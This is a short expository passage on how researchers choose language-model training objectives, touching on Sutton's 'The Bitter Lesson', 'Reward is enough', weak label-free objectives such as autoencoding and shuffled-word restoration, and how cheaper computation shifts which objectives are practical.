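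Sutton had made a broader version of this case in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge of a particular problem. Two years later, he co-wrote *Reward is enough*. A preference for general methods can therefore lead to reinforcement learning as easily as to next-token prediction, so it doesn't settle which objective to use.

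Some weak objectives also need no labels and work on any text. Autoencoding and restoring shuffled words meet both criteria, but did worse than other objectives in controlled trials. The criteria can shorten the list of candidates, and small trials can then rule out those that do worse by a margin well above the usual noise.

The set of practical objectives also changes over time. In 2008, Collobert and Weston chose an objective without probabilities, which was reasonable for the computers they had. But anyone who wanted to pick the objective of 2020 would also have had to foresee how cheap computation would become.
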